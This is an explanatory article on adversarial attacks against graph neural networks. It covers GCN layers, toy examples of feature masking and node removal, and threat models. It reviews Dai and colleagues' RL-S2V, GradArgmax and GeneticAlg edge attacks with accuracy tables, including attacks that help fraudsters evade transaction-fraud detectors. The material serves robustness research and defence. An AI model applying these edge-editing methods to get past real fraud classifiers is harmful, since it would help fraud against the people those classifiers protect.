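# Attacks on graph neural networks through their most influential nodes

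## Graph neural networks and the ways to attack them

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for connected things, such as papers that cite other papers, people who know each other, or atoms that share a chemical bond. It computes a representation of each thing from the descriptions of that thing and its neighbours. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) surveys twelve areas of use, including recommendation, fraud detection and drug discovery, and describes GNNs as the default model for data with this relational structure.

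Relying on neighbours usually improves a GNN's predictions, but it also means that an attacker who controls one account in a social network may be able to change the model's prediction for a different account. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of fraudsters who fake connections with high-credit customers to evade a fraud detector. Research on attacks against GNNs began to grow rapidly in 2018, when Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann altered both connections and descriptions in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (2018), and Dai, Li and colleagues altered only connections in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (2018). Much of the later research is about finding the few nodes where a change does the most damage.

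### What one layer computes

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. A node usually has features, a list of numbers that describes it. In a classification task, it also has a label, the class it belongs to. In a citation network, for example, the nodes are papers and the edges are citations. A paper's features record which words from a fixed vocabulary occur in it, and its label is its topic.

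The GNN that researchers attack most often is the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. One GCN layer computes, for every node *i*,

$$h_i^{(l+1)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in N(i)\cup\{i\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}\; h_j^{(l)}\, W^{(l)}\Big)$$

Here $h_j^{(l)}$ is the representation of node *j* after *l* layers; before the first layer, it is the node's features. The sum runs over node *i* and its neighbours, and $d_i$ is the number of nodes in that group, so a node with three neighbours has $d_i = 4$. The matrix $W^{(l)}$ holds the weights that the network learns in training, and all nodes share it. The function σ is nonlinear and usually replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer takes a weighted average over a node and its neighbours, with less weight on neighbours that have many edges, then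 multiplies the result by the learned matrix and applies σ. After the last layer, the softmax function turns the numbers into class probabilities, and the most probable class is the prediction.

A single layer mixes a node's features only with those of its direct neighbours. By the second layer, those neighbours' representations already contain the features of their own neighbours. After *L* layers, a node's features can affect only nodes up to *L* steps away. On the citation networks they tested, Kipf and Welling got their best results with two or three layers, so an attacker who alters one node's features there can expect to disturb nodes up to two or three steps away.

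### A graph of six nodes

As a small example of the reach, suppose node A has edges to B, C and D, D also has an edge to E, and E has an edge to F.

```
B
 \
  A --- D --- E --- F
 /
C
```

In this example, each node has a single number as its feature: A has 6, B and C have −9 each, D has 2, E has 1 and F has 3. A plain average over each node and its neighbours replaces the GCN's weights. *Meta-learning optimizes predictions of missing links in real-world networks* (2025) gives the formula for such a layer, which is the sum of the features of the node and its neighbours, divided by the number of neighbours plus one. A positive result means the class "blue" and a negative one means "red".

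One layer gives D the value (2 + 6 + 1)/3 = 3, so D is blue. An attacker changes A's feature from 6 to −6. D's value becomes (2 − 6 + 1)/3 = −1, and D turns red. B and C drop from −1.5 to −7.5 and stay red. E and F do not have A in their averages, so both keep the value 2. A second layer would carry the change through D to E, and a third would carry it to F.

The attacker alters A, the attacked node, to try to change the class of D, the target node. A is a natural choice because it has the most neighbours. An influence score estimates how much a change at a node affects the model's predictions, and it can be calculated from neighbour counts or from random walks along the edges. A's influence also depends on its neighbours, since A makes up half of B's average but only a third of D's.

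### Two tasks and three datasets

In node classification, the model works on one graph in which a few nodes have known labels, and it predicts the labels of the rest. In graph classification, it works on a collection of separate graphs and predicts one label for each by pooling the node representations, for example by adding them up. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) uses MUTAG, a graph classification dataset of 188 molecules with about 18 atoms each, labelled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium. Deleting one node from such a molecule removes more than a twentieth of the graph. A citation network has thousands of nodes, so one node can strongly affect those around it without noticeably changing the overall accuracy.

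Most experiments on node classification use the citation networks Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. Kipf and Welling trained on 20 labelled papers per class, tuned their settings on another 500 papers in total and tested on 1,000. Their figures follow, with the number of training labels calculated from the number of classes.

| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Features | Classes | Training labels | GCN accuracy | Accuracy without edges |
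|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 1,433 | 7 | 140 | 81.5% | 55.1% |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 3,703 | 6 | 120 | 70.3% | 46.5% |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 500 | 3 | 60 | 79.0% | 71.4% |

The last column gives results for an ordinary neural network that uses the features but not the edges. Using the edges raises accuracy by about 25 percentage points on Cora and Citeseer, but by fewer than eight on Pubmed. The edges help because connected nodes in these graphs tend to share a class, a property called homophily. An attacker who corrupts the edges can push accuracy below that of the network without edges, since misleading neighbours shift a node's average towards the wrong class. Bahi describes the same effect in fraud detection, where fraudulent accounts connect to legitimate ones and a carelessly designed GNN can perform worse than a model that ignores the edges.

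With so few labels, accuracy depends heavily on which papers have them. In *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation*, Shchur, Mumme and colleagues (2018) ran a GCN on Pubmed with the standard split into training, validation and test papers and got 79.0% accuracy. Another random split of the same sizes gave 69.5%, without any attack. The ranking of the four models they compared also changed.

The graph called "Cora" also varies between papers. Shchur and colleagues keep only its largest connected component. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) list 5,069 edges for Cora and 3,668 for Citeseer. They train on 10% of the nodes, which on Pubmed means almost 2,000 labels instead of 60. A loss of a few points is therefore hard to compare across papers unless their set-ups match.

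### Four ways to change a graph

An attacker can add or delete edges without changing the nodes or their features. In the six-node graph, adding an edge between A and F would raise F's average from 2 to about 3.3, because the average would include A's value of 6.

Altering features means changing a node's numbers but not its edges, as when A went from 6 to −6. For a paper in Cora, it would mean changing which words the paper appears to contain.

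Masking blanks a node's features, usually by setting them all to zero, and leaves the node and its edges in place. *Data Augmentation on Graphs* (2022) likewise defines feature masking as a change that keeps the topology the same. Masking is a special case of altering features, but it is worth naming separately because the attacker does not choose the new values. Setting features to zero can make a node unusual. In a citation network, for example, a masked paper appears to contain none of the vocabulary. *MBExplainer* (2024), a method for explaining predictions, also masks nodes with zeros, but it first rescales every feature to a mean of zero so that a masked node resembles an average one.

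Node removal deletes a node together with all its edges. Dai and colleagues point out that a series of edge changes can have the same effect, which is true for the other nodes' predictions. However, a node that has lost its edges remains in the graph, and *On Discprecncies between Perturbation Evaluations of Graph Neural Network Attributions* (2024) shows that its features can still affect the result. This matters in graph classification, where the pooling step includes isolated nodes.

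Removing a node can also split a graph. Without D, the six-node graph splits into A–B–C and E–F. If the attacker masks D instead, its edges remain, and in a two-layer network A's features still reach E through D. Yuan and colleagues, who were trying to explain predictions rather than attack them, set node features to zero instead of removing nodes when they measured how much a group of nodes contributes, because they considered graphs very sensitive to structural changes.

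Some attackers also inject new nodes, such as fake accounts, and link them to real ones. An attack through influential nodes instead uses nodes already in the graph.

### Masking and removal in numbers

D's average includes D itself, A and E. With the original features restored, D's value is (2 + 0 + 1)/3 = 1 if the attacker masks A and (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 if the attacker removes A. The sum is 3 in both cases, but masking still divides it by 3 because the blank node is counted in the average, while removal divides it by 2.

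With one layer of plain averaging, two classes and no bias term, the model always predicts the same class for a neighbour of A under both operations. The class depends only on the sign of the learned weight times the average, and a different positive divisor changes the size of that number but not its sign. The predicted probabilities can still differ, with the model more confident after removal.

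This no longer holds if the model is made a little more realistic by including a bias, a constant that the layer adds to its result. With a bias of −1.2, masking A gives D a score of 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, which makes its class red, while removing A gives a score of 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3, which makes it blue.

A second layer has a similar effect, even without a bias. Suppose there are two rounds of plain averaging with no nonlinear step between them. After the first round, the masked A has picked up a value of (0 − 9 − 9 + 2)/4 = −4 from its neighbours. D is at 1 and E at 2, so the second round gives D (1 − 4 + 2)/3, or about −0.33, which makes it red. If A is removed instead, D is at 1.5 and E at 2 after the first round, and the second round gives D (1.5 + 2)/2 = 1.75, which makes it firmly blue. A masked node still passes on its neighbours' values, here the two large negative numbers at B and C, while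 a removed node does not.

The GCN's own weights add a further complication, even with a single layer. When the attacker masks A, D and E each have a weight of 1/3 in D's average. Removing A lowers $d_D$ from 3 to 2, which raises D's weight to 1/2 but E's only to $1/\sqrt{2 \cdot 3}$, about 0.41. Because the two weights increase by different factors, the sign of the sum can change. If D had the feature 10 and E −11, masking A would give D a value of about −0.33, and removing A about +0.51. Removal also reaches one step further than a change of features. E is two steps from A, but removing A changes E's value after one layer because D's weight in E's average depends on how many neighbours D has.

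### Timing, knowledge, goals and budgets

An evasion attack changes the graph after training, when the model is fixed, whereas a poisoning attack changes it before training, so the model learns from corrupted data. Poisoning is harder to compute because the attacker has to anticipate what the model will learn from the altered graph. Zügner and colleagues argue that it is still the more realistic case for node classification, because the nodes to be classified are already in the graph during training, with only their labels missing. A model trained this way therefore has to be retrained on the altered graph.

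Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the model's parameters, the training data and the labels. Ngo and colleagues call this a strong and often unrealistic assumption, though Jin and colleagues defend it as a test of the worst case. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has the training data and labels but not the parameters. The attacker then usually trains a surrogate model as a stand-in, finds the changes that harm it most, and relies on those changes to fool the real model too. A black-box attacker has neither parameters nor labels and may only be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs.

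A targeted attack tries to make the model misclassify particular target nodes, while an untargeted attack tries to lower its accuracy over all test nodes. *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) calls untargeted attacks "global". In graph classification, however, Jin and colleagues use "targeted" for an attack that forces one specific wrong label on a graph and "untargeted" for one that can produce any wrong label. Zügner and colleagues also distinguish direct attacks, which alter the target node itself, from influencer attacks, which alter only other nodes, as when D was flipped by way of A.

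The budget limits how much the attacker may change. Zügner and colleagues, and Ngo and colleagues after them, write it as

$$\sum_{u}\sum_{i} |x_{ui} - x'_{ui}| \;+\; \sum_{u<v} |a_{uv} - a'_{uv}| \;\le\; \Delta$$

where $x_{ui}$ is feature *i* of node *u*, $a_{uv}$ is 1 if an edge joins *u* and *v* and 0 otherwise, and the primes mark the altered graph. When features are either 0 or 1, every flipped feature and every added or deleted edge costs one unit. Zügner and colleagues add that a small budget may not be enough to keep an attack unnoticed, and they also require the altered graph to keep a similar distribution of neighbour counts.

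This way of measuring an attack's size works badly for attacks on whole nodes. Removing A from the six-node graph counts as three changes if we count edges, but only one if we count nodes. For a hub with a hundred neighbours, the counts are a hundred and one respectively, so an attack that "removes only ten nodes" may be very large by the measure used for edge-changing attacks.

Accuracy is the share of evaluated nodes that the model classifies correctly, and the misclassification rate is the share it gets wrong after the attack. The two add up to 100% over the same nodes, so a GCN with 81.5% accuracy on Cora misclassifies 18.5% before any attack. Studies of targeted attacks, however, tend to evaluate a small, hand-picked group of nodes. Ngo and colleagues choose 50 target nodes at a time, all of which the model initially classifies correctly, then attack each one separately and restore the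 graph in between. A misclassification rate of 30% then means that 15 of 50 separate attacks succeeded, each with its own budget, not that accuracy fell by 30 points on any single altered graph.

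## The 2018 attacks of Dai and colleagues

The attacks that Dai and colleagues published in 2018 add or delete edges. They do not rank nodes by importance, mask them or remove them, although an attacker can combine several edge changes into a node change. Searching over edges is also harder than searching over nodes, because a graph of *n* nodes has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of nodes to connect or disconnect. That is 1,225 pairs in a graph of 50 nodes and about 194 million in Pubmed.

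According to the 2024 survey *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization*, Dai and colleagues were the first to formalise this kind of attack. Zügner and colleagues developed their own attack, Nettack, in parallel, using very different methods.

### The objective and the unchanged label

An attack starts from a trained classifier *f*, a graph *G*, a target node *c* and that node's true label *y*, and it produces an altered graph $\tilde G$. In graph classification there is no target node, and *y* is the label of the whole graph. The attacker solves

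$$\max_{\tilde G}\; \mathbb{1}\big[f(\tilde G, c) \neq y\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{I}(G, \tilde G, c) = 1$$

The attacker maximises a quantity that is 1 if the classifier mislabels the altered graph and 0 otherwise, so any wrong label counts as a success. These are evasion attacks because the classifier stays fixed. The function $\mathcal{I}$ is 1 if *y* is still the correct label after the change. Without this condition, the attacker could succeed by changing the correct answer. For example, if the task is to count the separate pieces of a graph, cutting one piece in two changes the correct count, and a model that still gives the old count has not been fooled in any meaningful sense.

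Dai and colleagues check the condition in two ways. For some tasks a perfectly correct classifier $f^*$ exists, and the altered graph passes if $f^*$ gives it the same label as the original:

$$f^*(G, c) = f^*(\tilde G, c)$$

Counting the pieces of a graph is such a task, because a simple program can walk along the edges and count. No such program exists for the topic of a paper in a citation network. There the attacker may make only a few edits, and only between nodes that were already close:

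$$|E \setminus \tilde E| + |\tilde E \setminus E| \le m \quad \text{and} \quad d_G(u,v) \le b \;\text{ for every edge } (u,v) \text{ in } \tilde E$$

Here $E$ and $\tilde E$ are the edges before and after the attack, *m* is the budget, and $d_G(u,v)$ is the number of steps between *u* and *v* in the original graph. The rule comes from friendship networks, where it looks suspicious to add or drop many friends in a short time, or to befriend someone with no mutual friends. With *b* = 2, a new edge can join only nodes that share a neighbour. If the attacker proposes a forbidden edit, the classifier ignores it.

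Even a small edit may change the true label. This is of little concern in citation networks, since adding or removing one citation does not change a paper's topic. It is more serious in payment networks, where a single transaction may make an account fraudulent.

### RL-S2V step by step

RL-S2V, the main attack, trains an agent by reinforcement learning. The agent tries edits and learns to favour those that lead to a reward. "S2V" stands for structure2vec, the GNN that turns the graph into numbers for the agent.

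At each step, the state consists of the graph as altered so far and the target node. The agent chooses two nodes and deletes the edge between them, or adds one if none exists. The attack ends after *m* edits, and an agent that needs fewer can use the rest on dummy edges. The agent receives a reward only at the end, which is +1 if the classifier is wrong and −1 if it is right. An attacker who can see the classifier's confidence as well as its predicted label can instead use the classifier's loss as the reward, so that failed attacks score higher the closer they came to succeeding.

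The agent has to work out which early edits led to a good ending, and it does so by Q-learning. A Q-value, $Q^*(s,a)$, is the total reward that follows if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and acts as well as possible from then on. It satisfies

$$Q^*(s, a) = r(s, a) + \gamma \max_{e} Q^*(s', e)$$

where *r* is the immediate reward, *s′* is the state after the edit, *e* stands for any edit the agent could make next, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Dai and colleagues set γ to 1 because the attack has a fixed, short length. With no reward before the end, the value of an early edit is then just the value of the best edit that can follow it. During training, the agent adjusts its estimates until the two sides of the equation roughly agree, and at each step it picks the action with the highest estimate. Dai and colleagues also tried advantage actor-critic, a method that trains the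 agent's choices more directly, but found Q-learning more stable.

Scoring every pair of nodes would take on the order of *n*² operations, so RL-S2V splits each edit into two choices. The agent first picks a node *u* and then a partner *v*, with a separate Q-function for each choice:

$$Q^{1*}(s, u) = \max_{v} Q^{2*}(s, u, v)$$

$$Q^{2*}(s, u, v) = r(s, (u,v)) + \max_{u'} Q^{1*}(s', u')$$

The value of picking *u* is the value of the best edit that has *u* at one end. If both functions are accurate, the two choices lead to the same edge as a search over all pairs, but the agent scores about 2*n* options instead of *n*²/2. On Pubmed, it would score about 39,000 options instead of 194 million.

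In the six-node graph from the previous section, the original features are 6 for A, −9 for B and C, 2 for D, 1 for E and 3 for F. F's only neighbour is E, so one layer of plain averaging gives F the value (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which makes it blue. Suppose the attacker wants to turn F red with one edit. Of the 15 possible pairs, only F and B or F and C work, because an edge between either pair gives F the value (3 + 1 − 9)/3, or about −1.67. A perfectly trained agent would therefore give B, C and F a score of +1 as the first node, and A, D and E a score of −1. If it picks F first, it gives B and C +1 as the partner and the other three −1. It compares 11 scores instead of 15, and the saving grows quickly with the size of the graph. If the attacker also had to obey the rule for small edits with *b* = 2, no single permitted edit would flip F, because B and C are both four steps away from it.

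The score for the first node is the closest thing in these attacks to an influence score, since it gives every node a number. However, it measures how good the best edge edit at a node is, not the effect of altering or removing the node itself.

To calculate these scores, the agent needs a description of each node and of the graph. Structure2vec builds one by repeating

$$\mu_v^{(k)} = \text{relu}\Big(W_3\, x_v + W_4 \sum_{u \in N(v)} \mu_u^{(k-1)}\Big)$$

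where $x_v$ holds the features of node *v*, $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, $W_3$ and $W_4$ are learned matrices, and relu replaces negative numbers with zero. Unlike a GCN, it adds up the neighbours' values without averaging them. For an attack on a whole graph, the sum of all the node descriptions stands for the state. For an attack on one node, the state combines the target's own description with the sum over the nodes around it. A small neural network then turns the description of a candidate node and that of the state into a score.

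Dai and colleagues train a single agent on all the graphs or target nodes, rather than a separate agent for each. This is harder, but the resulting agent can attack cases it has never seen. They also use the same two Q-functions for all *m* edits, although each edit could in principle have its own pair.

Dai (2020), in *Learning Neural Algorithms with Graph Structures*, describes RL-S2V as a variant of S2V-DQN, an earlier agent that builds solutions to optimisation problems such as the travelling salesman problem one node at a time. Each S2V-DQN action selects a single node, so to attack edges, RL-S2V had to split the choice of an edge into two node selections.

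A reward that comes only at the end gives the agent little to learn from when the budget is larger. ReWatt, a later attack by Ma and colleagues, moves existing edges instead of adding or deleting them, and rewards the agent after every move. *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* reports that ReWatt outperformed RL-S2V, and that Ma and colleagues attribute this partly to the reward and partly to a better balance between added and removed edges. RL-S2V is available in DeepRobust, a software library of attacks and defences, where by default it makes one edit and uses a reward that depends only on success or failure.

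### GradArgmax, GeneticAlg and random edits

RL-S2V suits an attacker who sees only the classifier's answers. Dai and colleagues add three other attacks for attackers with more knowledge or less.

GradArgmax is a white-box attack that uses the model's gradients. A gradient measures how the classifier's loss responds to a tiny change in a number, but an edge is either present or absent. GradArgmax therefore gives every pair of nodes a coefficient, 1 if an edge joins them and 0 if not, and multiplies any message between them by it. This leaves the predictions unchanged but lets the attacker calculate a gradient for every pair, including pairs without an edge. The attack adds a missing edge if the gradient is positive, since a larger coefficient would raise the loss, and deletes an existing edge if the gradient is negative, since a smaller one would. It greedily makes the permitted edit whose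 gradient is largest in absolute value until the budget runs out.

In the six-node example, the derivative of F's value with respect to the coefficient of a node with feature *x* is (*x* − 2)/2, if the divisor in the average also counts nodes by their coefficients. This gives −5.5 for B and C, 2 for A, 0 for D and −0.5 for E. To push F's value down, GradArgmax would connect F to B or C, which is the right choice. The actual drop is about 3.67 rather than 5.5, because the derivative describes a very small change and the attacker can only add a whole edge. In a larger network, that gap can lead the attack to pick the wrong edge.

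GeneticAlg evolves a population of altered graphs and scores each by the classifier's loss, so it needs the classifier's confidence but not its parameters. The best-scoring graphs become parents. A child keeps the edges its parents share and a random selection of those that only one parent has. Mutation then moves one end of an altered edge to a different node. Dai and colleagues used a population of 100 and ten rounds, so the attack can query the model about a thousand times for each case.

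Random sampling picks an edit at random and keeps it if the true label survives. It needs no access to the model at all.

| Attack | What the attacker needs from the model | Cost of proposing one attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Nothing | Constant |
| GradArgmax | Parameters and gradients | Order *n*² |
| GeneticAlg | Confidence for each altered graph | Order *n* plus the number of edges |
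| RL-S2V | Predicted labels during training, then nothing for new cases | Order *n* plus the number of edges |

The last column omits large constant factors. GeneticAlg repeats its computation for every graph it scores, and RL-S2V first needs a long training phase. The reward in RL-S2V also depends on the true label of each training case, which the attacker has to know or guess.

### Counting components in synthetic graphs

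Dai and colleagues tested the attacks on whole graphs using a task where the correct answer is always known. They generated 15,000 random graphs, 5,000 each with one, two and three connected components, which are pieces with no edges between them. The classifier, a structure2vec network, had to predict the number of components in each graph. The main attacks used one test set of 1,500 graphs. The graphs came in three size ranges, and the classifier used two to five propagation steps, which are equivalent to layers.

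An edit must leave the number of components unchanged. The attacker can therefore add an edge only between two nodes in the same component, and can delete an edge only if another path still connects its ends.

Dai and colleagues do not state the edge budget for this test, but it was very probably a single edge. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation* (2021) presents a rival attack, GRABNEL, and a rerun of RL-S2V on the graphs of 15 to 20 nodes. The rerun allowed one edge to be added or deleted, to match the original settings, and RL-S2V's final accuracy was similar to the original figure. In the examples that Dai and colleagues illustrate, the attack also adds a single edge.

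The table gives the classifier's accuracy on the 1,500 graphs, in per cent.

| Nodes | Steps | Unattacked | Random | GradArgmax | GeneticAlg | RL-S2V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–20 | 2 | 93.20 | 78.73 | 69.47 | 39.87 | 42.93 |
| 15–20 | 3 | 98.20 | 92.27 | 64.60 | 39.07 | 41.93 |
| 15–20 | 4 | 98.87 | 95.13 | 95.80 | 65.33 | 70.20 |
| 15–20 | 5 | 99.07 | 97.67 | 97.67 | 85.87 | 91.27 |
| 40–50 | 2 | 92.60 | 73.60 | 73.93 | 59.53 | 61.00 |
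| 40–50 | 3 | 96.20 | 78.60 | 64.80 | 55.67 | 59.20 |
| 40–50 | 4 | 97.53 | 82.80 | 70.53 | 53.70 | 58.73 |
| 40–50 | 5 | 97.93 | 85.73 | 75.47 | 42.48 | 49.47 |
| 90–100 | 2 | 94.60 | 74.47 | 72.00 | 65.47 | 66.07 |
| 90–100 | 3 | 97.47 | 74.13 | 66.20 | 63.20 | 64.07 |
| 90–100 | 4 | 98.73 | 80.93 | 67.80 | 61.60 | 64.47 |
| 90–100 | 5 | 98.20 | 82.80 | 68.07 | 61.13 | 64.67 |

On graphs of 40 to 50 nodes, with five steps, RL-S2V cut the classifier's accuracy from 97.93% to 49.47%, and GeneticAlg cut it to 42.48%, even though their edits did not change the correct answers. Guessing would give about 33%.

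The size of the accuracy loss depends heavily on the set-up, though. With five steps on graphs of 15 to 20 nodes, RL-S2V lowered accuracy only from 99.07% to 91.27%. Extra steps protected the classifier on these small graphs, made it more vulnerable on graphs of 40 to 50 nodes, and made little difference on the largest graphs. Dai and colleagues do not explain the pattern. The classifier may be more robust on small graphs because five steps often reach every node of a small component, so it can respond to the whole component at once. This does not explain why extra steps did harm on the medium-sized graphs.

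GeneticAlg did more damage than RL-S2V in all twelve settings, but it could see the classifier's confidence and ran a new search for each graph. The advantages of reinforcement learning are that it needs less information and can attack new graphs without a new search.

The comparison with random edits is less fair than it looks. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation* reports that the random attack in the original table had only one try per graph. In a rerun with up to 400 tries per graph, it became a very strong competitor. A graph of 15 to 20 nodes has only 105 to 190 pairs of nodes, so 400 random tries will cover most of the possible edits. Even a graph of 50 nodes has only 1,225 pairs, not many more than the thousand or so graphs that GeneticAlg can score. With a budget of one edge, much of an attack's success on small graphs comes from trying many edits.

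RL-S2V needs far more queries than GRABNEL because it repeatedly queries the classifier to train its agent. GRABNEL fits a simple statistical model to the results of earlier queries and uses it to choose the next edit. In the rerun, GRABNEL beat RL-S2V with at most 100 queries per graph. GRABNEL took between half an hour and an hour without a graphics processor. RL-S2V took about an hour and a half with a graphics processor and about twelve hours without one.

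GradArgmax used the most information about the model but did poorly. With four steps, it did slightly worse than a single random edit on graphs of 15 to 20 nodes, and with five it did exactly as well. Dai and colleagues suggest that the pooling step is the cause. Calculating gradients backwards through this step gives every node a share, so the gradients for most pairs of nodes are similar, and the largest one is a poor guide to which edge matters. The synthetic graphs probably make this worse, because all their nodes have the same feature and differ only in position.

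The graphs are synthetic, so the test also doesn't show how well the attacks work on real ones. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation* includes a test of GeneticAlg on Reddit discussion graphs, with edits limited to 3% of each graph's edge count, or about 18 edges on average. GeneticAlg cut a GCN's accuracy from 45.20% to 28.25%, while random edits cut it to 32.77%. On a graph isomorphism network, a GNN that sums over neighbours without averaging, GeneticAlg did hardly better than random edits. It cut accuracy from 48.40% to 42.35%, and random edits cut it to 42.77%. GRABNEL cut accuracy on the same network to 29.27%, so GeneticAlg had missed more damaging edits.

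### Deleting one edge near a target node

For node classification, Dai and colleagues attacked a GCN on Citeseer, Cora, Pubmed and a much larger graph called Finance. Finance records one day of transactions at an online retailer. It has about 2.4 million nodes, which represent buyers, sellers and credit cards, and about 8.1 million edges. On Finance, the GCN had to tell normal transactions from abnormal ones.

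The attacker could delete one edge within two steps of the target node and could not add any. The ban on adding edges is a strict limit, since adding edges usually does more harm than deleting them. A new edge can bring in a neighbour from the wrong class. The distance limit matters less, because in a two-layer GCN an edge further away has little or no effect on the target.

There were few enough options to try every permitted deletion. This exhaustive search gives the largest loss that any attack could cause under the same rules. The table again shows accuracy in per cent.

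| Attack | Citeseer | Cora | Pubmed | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unattacked | 71.60 | 81.00 | 79.90 | 88.67 |
| Random sampling | 67.60 | 78.50 | 79.00 | 87.44 |
| GradArgmax | 63.00 | 71.30 | 72.40 | 86.33 |
| GeneticAlg | 63.70 | 71.20 | 72.30 | 85.96 |
| RL-S2V | 62.70 | 71.20 | 72.80 | 85.43 |
| Exhaustive search | 62.50 | 70.70 | 71.80 | 85.22 |

On Cora, RL-S2V lowered the GCN's accuracy on 1,000 target nodes from 81.0% to 71.2%, adding 98 errors. Exhaustive search lowered it to 70.7%, adding 103, the most possible. Each target had its own deletion from the original graph, so the 9.8-point drop combines the results of 1,000 separate attacks.

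The three directed attacks came close to the maximum damage on the citation networks, and mostly differed by less than one point. The budget, rather than the quality of the search, limited the damage. GradArgmax, which was very weak on whole graphs, did as well as the others here because the prediction depends on one node's representation and its surroundings. Without pooling over the whole graph, the gradients differ more clearly from edge to edge.

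Deleting edges can at worst take away what the GCN gains from the graph. On Pubmed, exhaustive search removed nearly all of that gain, lowering accuracy to 71.8%, compared with the 71.4% that Kipf and Welling reported for a network that ignores edges. On Cora and Citeseer, accuracy stayed about 16 points above that network's results on the same datasets.

Exhaustive search with two deletions would lower accuracy to 60% or less. Dai and colleagues rejected this budget because the nodes have few edges. A paper in Citeseer has fewer than three on average, so deleting two can remove most of its neighbours, which is no longer a small edit.

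Accuracy on Finance fell less, from 88.67% to 85.43% under RL-S2V, perhaps partly because its nodes have more edges, almost seven on average, so each edge matters less. A three-point drop can still be costly in fraud detection. Dai and colleagues point out that there are so many daily transactions that fraudsters profit even if only one in a million is fraudulent.

### Attacks on unseen graphs and nodes

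In the tests so far, the attacker could query the classifier about the cases under attack. In a second round, the attacker had to alter new graphs or new target nodes without querying the classifier about them. GeneticAlg and GradArgmax cannot work under this condition, so only random sampling and RL-S2V, which uses its already trained agent, remain.

On whole graphs, the agent's attack worked about as well on new graphs as on those it had trained on. For graphs of 40 to 50 nodes and five steps, it cut accuracy on 150 new graphs from 98.67% to 44.67%, slightly lower than the 49.47% on the training graphs. For 15 to 20 nodes and five steps, it cut accuracy from 97.33% to 92.00%, while random edits raised it to 98.67%, a rise of only two graphs out of 150.

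Dai and colleagues conclude that the classifier makes consistent mistakes, which an agent can learn from one set of graphs and exploit in another. However, the new graphs came from the same random generator, and the agent attacked the same classifier. The result shows that the attack carries over to similar graphs, but not that it would work on a different model or on other kinds of graphs.

On node classification, the agent kept only part of its strength:

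| Dataset | Unattacked | Random sampling | RL-S2V | Exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 72.60 | 68.00 | 66.00 | 62.60 |
| Cora | 80.20 | 78.40 | 75.00 | 70.80 |
| Pubmed | 80.40 | 79.00 | 74.00 | 71.00 |
| Finance | 91.88 | 90.75 | 89.10 | 88.88 |

On Cora, RL-S2V caused a loss of 5.2 points out of a possible 9.4, or about 55%, compared with 95% on the nodes it had trained on. It caused about two thirds of the possible loss on Citeseer and Pubmed, and more than 90% on Finance. An attacker who can practise on some accounts can therefore do substantial damage to others without querying the model about them, which matters because many queries might expose the attacker.

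### What the altered graphs revealed about the classifiers

Dai and colleagues also used the attacks to find out what the classifiers had failed to learn. They looked at three graphs on which RL-S2V had fooled a classifier that counted components using four propagation steps. The classifier counted two components in the graph that had one, one in the graph that had two, and two in the graph that had three.

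In the graphs with two and three components, the agent joined two nodes that were four steps apart. A network with four steps should be able to detect that such nodes belong to the same component, so the new edge would make no difference. Dai and colleagues infer that the classifier did not use information from four steps away efficiently. In the graph with one component, the agent joined nodes only two steps apart, and the classifier then predicted two components.

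This kind of mistake suggests that the classifier did not count components by following edges. It had probably learned regularities in the random graphs that usually go with one, two or three components. The adversarial examples in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation* are consistent with this explanation. Most of them add an edge, which often forms a ring. Rings are rare in the original graphs, so they may have been unfamiliar to the classifier. An edge added inside a component always closes a loop, but the classifier had not learned from the training graphs that such loops do not affect the count.

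For node classification, Dai and colleagues examined edits that GradArgmax produced against a two-layer GCN. In one case, the attack deleted the edge between the target node and a neighbour of the same class. The GCN changed its prediction even though the target still had other neighbours of that class, a response they consider oversensitive.

Dai and colleagues found another mistake reasonable. The edge in question joined the target to a node of a different class, but that node connected it to a large community of the target's own class, two steps from the target. The importance of an edge can thus depend less on the node at its other end than on the nodes beyond that one. Counting the target's neighbours of its own class would not have shown that this edge mattered.

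### Dropping edges during training

A common defence is adversarial training, in which the model also learns from altered examples with their correct labels. Dai and colleagues expected this to help on graphs, since the number of possible graphs with a given set of nodes is finite. They note that in the component-counting task it would simply amount to a larger training set. They tested deleting random edges from the whole graph at every training step, which takes less computation.

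This differs from dropout, a standard technique that switches off random units inside a neural network, because dropping an edge alters the graph itself. In a GCN, it also changes the weights on other edges. Dai and colleagues call the method a form of adversarial training, but no attacker chooses the edges, so the model is not trained on the worst cases.

Edge dropping during training helped only slightly. The table shows how many points RL-S2V lowered each model's accuracy from its unattacked level, with ordinary training and with edge dropping.

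| Dataset | Unattacked, ordinary | Unattacked, edge dropping | Loss, ordinary | Loss, edge dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 71.60 | 71.30 | 8.9 | 7.4 |
| Cora | 81.00 | 81.70 | 9.8 | 8.9 |
| Pubmed | 79.90 | 79.50 | 7.1 | 6.6 |
| Finance | 88.67 | 88.55 | 3.2 | 2.8 |

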